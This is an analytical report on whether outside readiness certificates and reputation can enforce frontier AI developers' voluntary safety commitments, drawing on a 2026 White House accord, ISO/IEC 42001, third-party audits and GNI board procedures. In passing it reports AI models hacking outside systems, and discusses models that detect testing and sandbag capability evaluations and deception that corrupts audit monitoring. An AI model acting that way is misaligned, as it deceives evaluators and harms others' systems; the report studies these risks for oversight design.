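# Certifying AI Developers: Whether Outside Certificates and Reputation Can Enforce Voluntary Safety Commitments

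## Voluntary commitments, certificates and the argument that joins them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023 they have made voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety, such as to test models before release and to let outsiders check parts of the work. No law requires a company to make these promises, and no court enforces them as such, though a company that lies to customers or investors about its safety work may break other laws. A developer can make a commitment alone, by publishing a safety framework (its own policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards), or with others, by joining a charter.

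One proposed way to make developers keep these promises is a readiness certificate, a time-limited attestation that a developer has the safeguards, procedures and staff needed for systems up to a stated level of capability. A board drawn from industry, government, civil society and science would grant it. Buyers and investors would favour developers that hold the certificate, and a developer that broke its promises would lose both the certificate and the business that came with it. The scheme as a whole is hypothetical, since no known body issues such a certificate to frontier developers today, but certificates are routine in many other industries and AI companies have begun to promise outside audits.

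### A voluntary commitment: the White House Accord of 2026

President Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The company signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

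The one-page document centers on four steps, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces nearly in full. First, each company promises to run internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model does what its developer intends) during training and deployment. These controls are to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and has to make sure that someone acts on them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

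A company that did none of this would face no legal consequence under the Accord. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document has no legal force, contains no penalties, and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The Accord also doesn't set qualifications for auditors, a test of independence, a method of assessment or a duty to publish the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and, as Rugaber and colleagues reported, suggested that about ten people would oversee it.

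The original text also had no deadlines. Those came on 3 December 2026, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. According to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are to follow by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is softer, saying only that the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January to review compliance. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies are to draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. The deadlines make it easier to check whether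 a company has hired an auditor as promised, but they do not help an outsider judge whether the auditor is any good.

Reactions to the Accord covered much of the wider dispute over voluntary commitments. Zuckerberg called it "a start", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he doubted it was wise to trust self-policing so much. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. A commitment is easy to keep but changes little if a company already does what it promises. According to the same report, the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them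 before.

The Accord has two main forerunners. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to safeguards at the White House. The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023) noted that government regulators would not enforce them. Some of the safeguards called for third-party oversight, but Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) found no detail on who would do the auditing. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Companies have kept the two sets of promises unevenly.

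### What certification adds

Certification is an attestation, after assessment, that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated criteria. The standard vocabulary for AI certification comes from *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), which drew it from management research. The object is the thing being certified. The applicant controls the object and applies for the certificate. The assessor gathers and judges the evidence, the certifier grants the certificate or refuses it, and the audience is everyone who relies on the result. In the paper's example, a corporation applies for a certificate for its AI system, a consulting firm assesses the system, a government agency certifies it, and consumers use the certificate to decide what to buy.

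The object of a readiness certificate would be the developer, including its safeguards, procedures and people. The developer would also be the applicant. The certifier would be a multi-stakeholder board, with seats divided among groups with different interests, and it might leave the assessment to a separate technical body. The audience would include corporate and government buyers, investors and insurers. One actor can fill several of these roles. When the applicant is also the certifier, this is called self-certification. It creates a clear conflict of interest, although Cihon and colleagues think that audits and liability can sometimes contain it.

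Of the elements on this list, the Accord provides only for an assessor, an external auditor who reports to a committee of the company's own board. No outside body writes the criteria or decides whether the company has met them. The signatories declared that the four steps would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but a company may keep every audit report to itself, leaving this audience to rely on the company's own account of the results.

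Several other practices have similar names and do different work:

- In a model evaluation, testers measure what one model can do or tends to do, for example how much it helps a novice to write malicious software. The outcome is a measurement, and somebody still has to decide whether it is acceptable.
- In an audit, the auditor examines whether an organisation's controls or records are what the organisation claims. The outcome is a set of findings, often confidential.
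- Certification can draw on evaluations and audits, but it ends in a decision against stated criteria which outsiders can use without reading the evidence.
- A rating places companies on a scale. The rater can work from public information, and does not need the company to apply or even to cooperate.
- Accreditation is approval of the assessors or certifiers by a higher body. An accredited auditor has shown that it is competent to audit, which is no finding about any particular developer.
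- A licence is permission from the state. A developer without a certificate may go on building and selling its models, while a developer without a required licence may not.

Certificates and licences are less distinct than the list suggests. Some certificates are compulsory, such as the CE mark that various products need before sale in the European Union, and these work much like licences. The readiness certificate is voluntary, so any force it has must come from the people who look at it.

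### Why outsiders cannot check for themselves

A buyer of an AI system has to find a good supplier and then check whether the supplier is doing what it agreed to do. Cihon and colleagues call these problems selection and monitoring. Both are hard because the supplier knows far more than the buyer.

Credence attributes, such as bias, are those that outsiders can identify only through many observations or at great cost. A hospital that tries out a medical chatbot in ten conversations will not notice that the chatbot gives slightly worse advice to one group of patients, but someone who collected ten thousand conversations might. A certifier can therefore help simply by carrying out one thorough study that no single buyer could afford.

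Outsiders cannot observe Potemkin attributes, however long they watch, because the evidence lies inside the company. One such attribute is how thoroughly a developer tested a model before release. On the day the companies signed the Accord, the New York Times published an account based on internal OpenAI emails. According to Duball's summary, executives had pressed for faster testing, and staff concerns about security went unheeded months before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Customers could not have learned this by using the product.

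Most of what the Accord's signatories promised is of the Potemkin kind. A customer cannot see controls that operate during training, tell whether the internal team has any real power, or know whether a problem the team reported in March was still open in June. This is the best reason for wanting an outside assessor, and it means the assessor needs inside access to the company. Cihon and colleagues insist that assessors should continuously gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. They also warned in 2021 that methods for verifying safety and security were still under development.

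### Two ways in which a certificate can mislead

Symbol-substance decoupling occurs when a developer holds a certificate whose criteria it does not meet. For example, a monitoring system might pass an assessor's inspection, only for engineers to switch it off later whenever a training run falls behind schedule. Cihon and colleagues also use the term for wrongly refusing a certificate, but wrongly granting one is the more serious error for enforcement, because a developer that can hold a certificate without meeting its criteria has no reason to meet them.

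In means-ends decoupling, the developer meets every criterion, but the criteria do not produce the safety they were written for. For example, a certificate might require exhaustive tests before public release. A developer could honestly pass them all and still have a model break into another company's computers during training, which the criteria did not cover. The Accord's first step covers training as well as deployment, which closes this gap, at least on paper. Cihon and colleagues trace such failures to three kinds of mistake. Criteria may be too uniform for the circumstances, fix one problem but worsen another elsewhere, or be so rigid that they stop applicants from finding a better solution.

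The remedies for the two failures conflict. Precise, fixed criteria are the easiest to check and the hardest to fake, but AI changes within months, so they soon fail to match current dangers. Looser criteria, such as a duty to have "effective" controls, stay relevant for longer, but the result then depends heavily on the assessor's judgement and how persuasive the applicant is.

There is evidence that certification can avoid both failures. Studies reviewed by Cihon and colleagues found that firms certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, were more likely to have the management practices it calls for, and that firms with those practices had better environmental performance. But these are correlations, and well-run firms may both pollute less and be more willing to apply for a certificate. The same review reports that applicants sometimes adopt one part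 of a standard in earnest and another for show. Firms with higher revenues tended to adopt standards more substantively because they had the resources, which is mildly encouraging for an industry of very large companies.

### The argument

The case for enforcing voluntary safety commitments through certificates and reputation rests on five premises.

1. Experts can state readiness as criteria that an assessor can check.
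2. A board can judge developers against these criteria fairly and on accurate evidence.
3. The certificate earns a developer more than it costs.
4. When a developer breaks its commitment, others detect the breach and punish it.
5. The resulting loss is greater than what the developer gains by breaking the commitment during a race with its rivals.

If all five are true, developers will keep their commitments out of self-interest, and certificates and reputation together can enforce commitments that no court enforces.

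The argument needs every premise. Criteria that miss the real dangers lead to means-ends decoupling, and a board that relies on bad evidence, or that its own members can pressure, leads to symbol-substance decoupling. Even a sound certificate will attract few applicants if it brings them no commercial benefit. That benefit could come mainly from a procurement advantage (a better chance of winning contracts because the buyer requires or favours the certificate) or from easier terms from investors and insurers. Cihon and colleagues argue that a voluntary programme can succeed without regulation where customers want what it certifies, so the third premise depends on whether AI companies' customers want what the certificate covers.

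The last two premises concern deterrence, and they depend on each other. Let *G* be what a developer gains by breaking its commitment, *L* what it loses if others find out and react, and *p* the probability that they do. The developer should expect to lose by breaking its commitment only if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. If outsiders catch and punish one breach in four, the loss must be more than four times the gain. With no court involved, *L* consists of the lost certificate and the reputational penalty, which is the loss a firm suffers, beyond any fines and damages, because customers, investors or staff trust it less. A race can raise *G*, since being first with a stronger model is worth more when rivals are close behind. It may also lower *L*, if customers feel they need the strongest model, whoever makes it.

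*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. Sums this large give a developer a strong motive to break a safety commitment, but if it needs the trust of new shareholders, it also has a strong motive not to be caught. The balance between these motives may differ by commitment. Hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer very little, while holding back a finished model when a rival releases one could make it lose the lead.

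## What a readiness certificate would attest

The argument's first premise is that experts can state readiness as criteria that an assessor can check. Before anyone can write such criteria, they have to decide whether the certificate covers a single model, the developer's procedures for managing AI, or the developer as a whole.

### Models, management systems and whole developers

For a model certificate, an assessor tests one model and certifies it if the results stay within a limit. But developers run many models at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions research models, preview versions for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A developer may use its most capable model internally before selling access to it. An assessor who tested only the public model would learn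 nothing about the internal one, even if it could do far more damage.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is right about the part the auditor examined but misleading about the company. Overlooking a model is one way to make this error. A developer may also add a tool or loosen a filter after the test, so that customers use a different system from the one that passed. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm once other software connects it to tools and lets it work through a long task. Or the developer may protect its public service well but leave its model weights poorly secured. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

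A certificate for management procedures applies to the organisation, so it could in principle cover internal models too. But its assessor examines how the company manages risk and does not measure the risk itself.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole developer, including its models and the systems around them, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for its computing use may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding a training run. A readiness certificate should cover the whole developer because the signatories of the White House Accord made promises about how their companies would behave. A hospital that buys a chatbot would still need to know how the chatbot performs with its own patients and staff, and Brundage and colleagues accept that such uses need separate assessments.

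### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

The closest existing certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines for handling AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and decide how to treat them, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct failures. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), an annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023), so a frontier developer and a small firm that uses a chatbot can hold the same certificate.

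Suppose a developer records malicious hacking as a risk of its model, chooses a filter as the treatment, puts someone in charge and reviews the risk every quarter. This could satisfy the auditor even if a competent hacker could get round the filter in an afternoon. The standard requires the developer to monitor and measure performance, but the developer decides what to measure.

Several recent works make the same distinction. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes an assurance method for AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, separates conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 from evaluation of the AI system, and notes that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the standard for certifying bodies states this limit explicitly. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that a certificate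 does not automatically mean that a company complies with the European Union's AI Act.

The scheme has a working system of accredited certifiers, which a readiness certificate would also need. But accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on adoption as thin.

### Checking a developer against its own promises

In a third-party compliance review, an outsider assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The most complete design comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses who should do the review, what they should see and what should happen afterwards. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission such reviews.

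No type of firm has all the skills the review requires. Homewood and colleagues rated six types. They gave the Big Four accounting firms high marks for risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling sensitive information, but a low mark for AI expertise. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research scored high on AI expertise and low on compliance work. The paper therefore suggests that an accounting firm lead the review and hire an evaluation firm as a subcontractor.

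The reviewer could draw on four tiers of information:

- Structural information shows how the company means to govern itself, for example organisation charts and board minutes.
- Procedural information shows how it turns policy into process, for example internal reports and approval emails.
- Operational information shows what staff do in practice. The reviewer interviews them, sits in on meetings and follows a task from start to finish.
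- Technical information comes from the models and infrastructure, for example test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

Each tier makes the findings more reliable but also increases the risk of a leak. A reviewer limited to organisation charts and signed statements could confirm that a safety officer exists, but not whether engineers consult the officer.

The reviewer then has to turn the framework's promises into something measurable. Homewood and colleagues favour a control framework, which breaks each promise into specific checks. One of their examples is the objective that a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) should stay accurate after release. The reviewer might check whether the company has appointed two people to monitor the safety case, reviews threats every quarter and meets after each release. The reviewer can answer each of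 these with a yes or a no, but a company could pass every check and still have an inaccurate safety case.

Companies have wide discretion over what happens after a review. They may publish nothing, announce only that a review took place, or publish a summary or a detailed report. A company that finds a breach might delay releases until it has fixed the problem, or carry on as before. In the paper's "minimalist" package, a Big Four firm reads structural documents at a time that suits the company, the review is publicly acknowledged, and nothing is delayed. This may be a sensible first exercise, but a buyer could learn very little from it. The "comprehensive" package includes all four tiers of information, an annual review, a published summary, and delays to certain actions until the company complies in key areas. A certificate meant to enforce promises would need something close to the comprehensive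 package, plus a rule that the developer cannot choose which findings to accept.

### How much confidence an assessment can give

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problem, even if one spent three weeks testing a model from outside and the other spent three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. The cost figures below are their own rough estimates.

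| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Access to several model versions through a software interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; computing records; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
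| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

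AAL-2 differs from AAL-1 mainly in that the auditor relies less on the company's word. An AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the tested model is the one in use, and confirms from records that staff followed the release procedure.

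Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, given investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

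This timetable is a problem for the enforcement argument, because an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, and a developer in a race has a motive to break a promise and hide it. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. An AAL-2 audit could therefore catch a careless developer but might well miss one that cheats deliberately.

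### Certifying outcomes instead of process

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a Digital Trust Council paper, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) object to the emphasis on procedures. They compare an AI system to a car. Buyers want to know how the car was built, but they also rely on performance tests, and someone tracks accidents once it is on the road. The paper scores ten governance instruments by desk research and rates ISO/IEC 42001 "Strong" for assurance and "None" for impact. None of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

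The proposed remedy is an independent certificate for deployed systems, with higher tiers for stronger evidence of good results, such as better access to a service. Papakonstantinou and colleagues respond to the objection that this would demand too much measurement by pointing out that frontier developers already produce evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records. This only partly answers the objection, because those records mostly concern risk, and the paper concedes that no mature, widely adopted measures of benefit exist.

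Outcomes are also a poor basis for deciding whether a developer is ready to build its next model. They arrive after release, when the decision has already been made, and the harms that worry frontier developers most are rare. If a developer's practices carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it would still have about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years, so a clean record would be weak evidence that those practices were safe. Evidence of benefit does not help either, since a company whose model helps millions of children learn to read may store its weights carelessly.

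The proposal does expose a weakness in process criteria, since a company can satisfy them without anyone checking whether they work. Failures smaller than a disaster are common enough to count, so a readiness assessor could use a developer's incidents and near misses as evidence of whether its controls work.

### A hypothetical certificate

The following example is hypothetical. No board has adopted these criteria, and the numbers only illustrate the kind of rule an assessor could apply.

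A developer applies for a certificate covering models that can, with their safeguards switched off, break into an ordinary company's network without human help. The certificate does not cover models that can break into a well-defended bank or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. To check this limit, the board picks a set of tasks called "ceiling tests". A model that completes any of them is above the certified level.

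| Criterion | Evidence | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Inventory of every copy; access logs; a simulated theft by outside testers | Testers with four weeks and an ordinary employee's login fail to remove the weights |
| Dangerous-capability testing | The developer's test records; reruns by the assessor; private tests on models without safeguards | The developer tested every frontier model before its first internal use; reruns match its results; no model completes a ceiling test |
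| Incident reporting | Incident log, compared with monitoring alerts and staff interviews | The developer reported every serious incident within 72 hours; the assessor finds no unreported one |
| Authority to halt | Written powers; past decisions; an unannounced drill | A named safety officer can stop a training run or a release within one hour, without the chief executive's consent |
| Staff reporting channels | Confidentiality agreements; an anonymous survey; private interviews | Staff may contact the assessor directly; every report gets an answer within 30 days; the assessor finds no retaliation |

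The assessment takes place at AAL-2 and covers internal models as well as public ones. The developer has to pass all five criteria. Papakonstantinou and colleagues admire LEED, a rating system for green buildings, because a building can earn certification without a perfect score on any single criterion. Such trade-offs work for buildings, where good insulation can make up for a garden that uses a lot of water, but they would be dangerous here because excellent testing does not make up for stolen weights.

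A drill shows that the safety officer can stop a training run, but not that the officer would do so when a rival is about to release a stronger model. Past decisions, if there are any, would be better evidence. On the fifth criterion, Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a successful release, so the assessor should treat a survey without complaints with some caution.

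The certificate expires after twelve months. Homewood and colleagues note that annual reviews are standard in many industries, and the three years usual under ISO/IEC 42001 would be very long for a frontier developer. But even twelve months is too long to rely on a single assessment. According to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They want certificates that list the conditions on which they rest and lose force when those conditions change. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new assessment, so the hypothetical certificate names the events that reopen the case:

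- a model completes a ceiling test, or the developer starts a training run that it expects to produce such a model;
- someone steals model weights, or a model enters an outside system without permission;
- the developer removes or weakens a safeguard that the assessor relied on;
- the safety officer leaves, loses powers or has a halt order overruled;
- an employee gives the assessor credible evidence of a breach.

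The certificate's scope is narrow. None of its five criteria addresses emotional dependence on AI or encouragement of self-harm, which Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover. The certificate should state its scope plainly enough that no school mistakes it for proof that a chatbot is suitable for children.

### Hard cases

Four months after receiving the certificate, the developer trains a far more capable model, which completes several ceiling tests. The certificate does not cover this model, so the assessor reopens the case. Until the assessor has finished, the developer may neither release the model nor use it internally. A rule that stopped only the release would leave out internal use, as a model certificate does. The assessor can probably reuse much of the evidence on staff channels and incident reporting, but needs to repeat the security tests because a stronger model will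 attract more skilled thieves.

A new AAL-2 assessment takes months, and a rival may release first in that time. Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist reviews that can delay a release. There is also a gap before the case reopens, because the developer learns what the model can do only by testing it. Running the ceiling tests at intervals during training would shorten this gap but not eliminate it.

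A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well for the assessor and differently after release. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Such a model would fail the ceiling tests and appear to stay within the certified level, although it was capable of much more. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that METR no longer considers capability testing before release sufficient on its own.

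More access helps auditors look for sandbagging. At AAL-2 they use their access to a model's inner workings, and at AAL-3 they also monitor its behaviour continuously in actual use, where there are fewer signs of a test. Neither method can establish for certain whether a model is sandbagging. The levels mainly describe how well an auditor can rule out error or deception by the company, and an honest company may be mistaken about its own model. Even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues allow for unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques.

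The assessor should therefore treat a low score as a lower bound on what the model can do, and require safeguards that would work even if the score were wrong, such as limits on the model's access to outside systems. The first premise is weaker for capability testing than for the other four criteria because the capability level on the certificate depends on establishing whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. That is much harder than establishing whether a safety officer can stop a training run.

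A developer can fully comply with a weak framework. Homewood and colleagues quote a clause under which Anthropic "may also solicit external expert input" before it makes certain decisions. A company complies with such a clause whether or not it asks anyone. They also note, citing Meta and OpenAI, that some developers define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released, so a rival's carelessness could lower the standard that a reviewer applies. A compliance review would rightly pass a developer that followed such a framework, because it checks only whether a company keeps to its framework. A separate adequacy review is needed to judge whether the framework is good enough.

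The hypothetical certificate avoids this problem by using the same outside criteria for every applicant at a given level. A developer with a weak framework would fail even if it followed that framework faithfully. But Brundage and colleagues find no accepted set of criteria detailed enough for frontier systems, so the board would have to decide how strong an attack the weights must withstand and how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Any developers on the board would have a commercial interest in the answers.

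## How a multi-stakeholder board would grant, refuse and withdraw it

The second premise is that a board can judge developers fairly and on accurate evidence. The accuracy of the evidence depends mostly on the assessor, while fairness depends on who sits on the board, what members may read, how they vote, and what happens if they cannot agree.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, already uses such a board to judge technology companies. Its members are companies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), investors and academics. They have agreed on principles for protecting free expression and privacy when governments demand user data or the removal of content. Every two to three years, an outside assessor examines each member company, and the board then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the principles and is improving over time. The *GNI Assessment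 Toolkit* (2024) describes the procedure in enough detail to show where a readiness board could go wrong.

### From application to deliberation

A developer would first apply for a certificate at a stated capability level and list all its models, including internal ones. It could narrow the assessment by leaving a model off the list or calling it an experiment, so the board's staff should compare the list with the developer's computing records before they accept the application. A new GNI member assesses itself after one year and has an outside assessment later. That schedule would be too slow for a frontier developer, since the hypothetical certificate lasts only twelve months.

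The assessor then writes a report. At GNI, the company picks its assessor from an accredited list and negotiates the fee, which raises questions about the assessor's independence. The company may also write the first draft of most of the report, leaving the assessor to check it. Besides the company's procedures, the report typically covers eight cases that show how the company behaved in practice. Members from outside the companies suggest cases, but the company and the assessor make the final choice. The assessor must explain in the report why any suggestion was turned down. A readiness board should copy this rule. Then, if a member suggested examining the week when a model broke into another company's network and the developer steered its assessor away from it, the report would at least show that the case had been turned down and give a reason.

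The developer should then be able to reply and correct any mistakes the assessor made. GNI gives a company two chances to correct the draft and remove confidential material before any board member sees it. The assessor needs the company's permission to include non-public information, but must state whether it had enough access and point out any withheld information that materially affected its work, so the board knows that something is missing but not what it is. A readiness board could ask for both the assessor's original report and the developer's reply, with only narrowly defined secrets removed. It would also need a deadline, perhaps two weeks, so that a developer couldn't delay an unfavourable report by continuing to dispute it.

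Members then read the report and discuss it. GNI used to leave this to its full board, but for the assessment cycle that began in 2024 it gave the first decision to a task force of members because, according to *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, the membership had grown much faster than the board. Reviewers can read the report online for three weeks before they meet, but cannot download or print it. They spend at least an hour on each company and may question both the company and the assessor. The assessor may not reveal anything beyond the report, and reviewers may not try to get the assessor to do so.

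These rules favour the company even if everyone follows them honestly. Its representatives have worked with the material for months, while an academic on the task force has read it on a screen between other duties. The difference in knowledge would be greater on a readiness board, where the evidence would include system logs and capability tests. Civil society members would need their own technical advisers, and the board would have to pay for them. Without advisers, these members would probably defer to the industry members, who understand the tests best and have the most to gain from the result.

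### Twelve votes and three rules

Suppose a readiness board has twelve seats, three each for industry, government, civil society and science. The applicant has no seat, all twelve members vote, and an abstention counts as a vote against.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass a motion | Fewest members who can block it | Can industry block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 7 of 12 | Any 6 | No, it needs 3 allies |
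| Two-thirds | 8 of 12 | Any 5 | No, it needs 2 allies |
| Majority in every group | At least 2 of 3 in each group | 2 from the same group | Yes, with 2 votes |

Blocking a motion to grant a certificate leaves the developer without one, but blocking a motion to refuse or withdraw a certificate protects the developer.

Suppose all three industry members, all three government members and one scientist support a motion to grant a certificate. With seven votes, it passes under a simple majority, although no civil society member supports it. It fails under a two-thirds rule or a rule that every group must agree. Now suppose the board votes on whether to withdraw a certificate after a thief has copied a developer's weights. The nine members from outside industry and one industry member vote to withdraw it. Ten votes to two is enough under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. But if every group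 must agree, the motion fails because two of the three industry members oppose it. Those two come from rival developers and may fear the same treatment next year.

A board could avoid this by requiring eight votes, or two-thirds, to grant a certificate but only seven to withdraw one. Doubt would then count against the developer in both cases. Requiring a majority in every group for grants would be stricter, but two government members could then deny a certificate to a company that had quarrelled with the administration, and two campaigners who opposed all frontier development could deny one to every company. The two-thirds rule is probably better for grants, because blocking one takes five members and no group has more than three.

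The outcome of a deadlock matters as much as the voting threshold. A readiness certificate expires, so a developer must win a new vote to keep it, and if the board deadlocks, the certificate lapses. At GNI, a company stays a member until the board votes to remove it, so deadlock helps the company.

GNI also gives companies more weight than the twelve-seat example does. In its template for task force votes, companies have six votes, NGOs three, academics two and investors one. A finding needs eight votes in total and at least half of each group, so four companies, two NGOs, both academics or the one investor can block it. If the company under assessment holds one of the six company votes, it has to stand aside, and three of the remaining five companies can then block a finding. The template has one box for a super-majority finding of good faith and another for a super-majority finding against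 the company, but none for a vote that falls short of both, such as seven to five.

The full board works in much the same way, with an independent chair as a thirteenth member. The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter* requires two-thirds of the board's members and at least half of each group to agree before the board can place a company under special review or expel it. The other companies could therefore block an expulsion even if the NGOs, academics, investor and chair all supported it.

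### From publication to appeal

GNI publishes the board's finding on each company but may include non-public information only with that company's permission. The board and the assessed companies agree on what to tell the public. Each company then reports on its own assessment, in a format of its choice, normally within six months. If it announces the result early, GNI wants it to avoid words such as "compliance" and "pass". This is sensible because a finding of good faith is not a pass mark, but it gives customers little basis for comparing two companies.

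A readiness board would have to publish more: the capability level, any conditions, the expiry date and the reasons for the decision. Refusals are harder to handle, since a developer that expects one can withdraw its application before the vote. If the board announces every application when it arrives, outsiders will notice when a developer withdraws one. Some developers may then not apply at all, particularly before buyers start asking for the certificate.

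The developer still has to be monitored after publication. When a GNI assessment finds a problem, the company draws up a corrective plan, including the measures of success and the timetable, and reports its progress to GNI's executive director. A developer that wrote its own plan could choose milestones it was sure to reach, so the readiness board should set the milestones itself and have the assessor check whether the developer meets them.

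Complaints are a weak point at GNI. Its charter promises a procedure suited to its size and resources, but until one exists, GNI forwards complaints about a company to that company. An engineer who discovered that her employer had switched off a safeguard would have little reason to report it to such a board. Under the hypothetical certificate, she could complain directly to the assessor, so the board's industry members could not suppress a complaint about a colleague or learn a rival's secrets from it.

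GNI's main step short of expulsion is a special review, which lasts 120 days. The board can extend it for as long as the company needs to fix the problem, and the company remains a member in the meantime. A developer could release a new model in 120 days. For the most serious events, such as stolen weights or a model entering an outside system without permission, a readiness certificate should be suspended automatically, and the board should vote on whether to lift the suspension. The developer would then want a quick decision, whereas under GNI's rules it would benefit from delay. But a false alarm could lose an innocent developer a contract, so the board would have to meet within days.

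A suspended developer also needs a way to appeal. If a GNI task force finds against a company, the company can attend the board meeting that makes the final decision, but the charter describes no appeal to anyone outside the board. For a readiness certificate, a small panel whose members had not voted on the case could check whether the board had followed its own rules and had evidence for its decision. The suspension should stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise developers would appeal just to gain time.

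### What GNI's board has decided

The board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) reached favourable findings in all nineteen company assessments across three of its assessment cycles. The first cycle covered Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, and Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* praised GNI's efforts as leading the sector. In the second cycle, in 2015/16, GNI found Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo compliant. Eleven companies took part in the fourth, in 2021/22, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia and Vodafone, according to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*. GNI's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* announced that the board had found all eleven to be making good-faith efforts.

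There are innocent explanations. Companies that care about free expression are more likely to join, and they know the assessment is coming. The standard, good faith with improvement over time, is also modest enough that a company can meet it despite serious mistakes. The board adds recommendations to its findings, and later assessments check whether the company has acted on them. But an outsider cannot tell whether the board has nineteen good companies or is unwilling to fail any. This is a serious weakness in a certificate meant to enforce promises, because buyers can't use it to choose between companies that all hold it.

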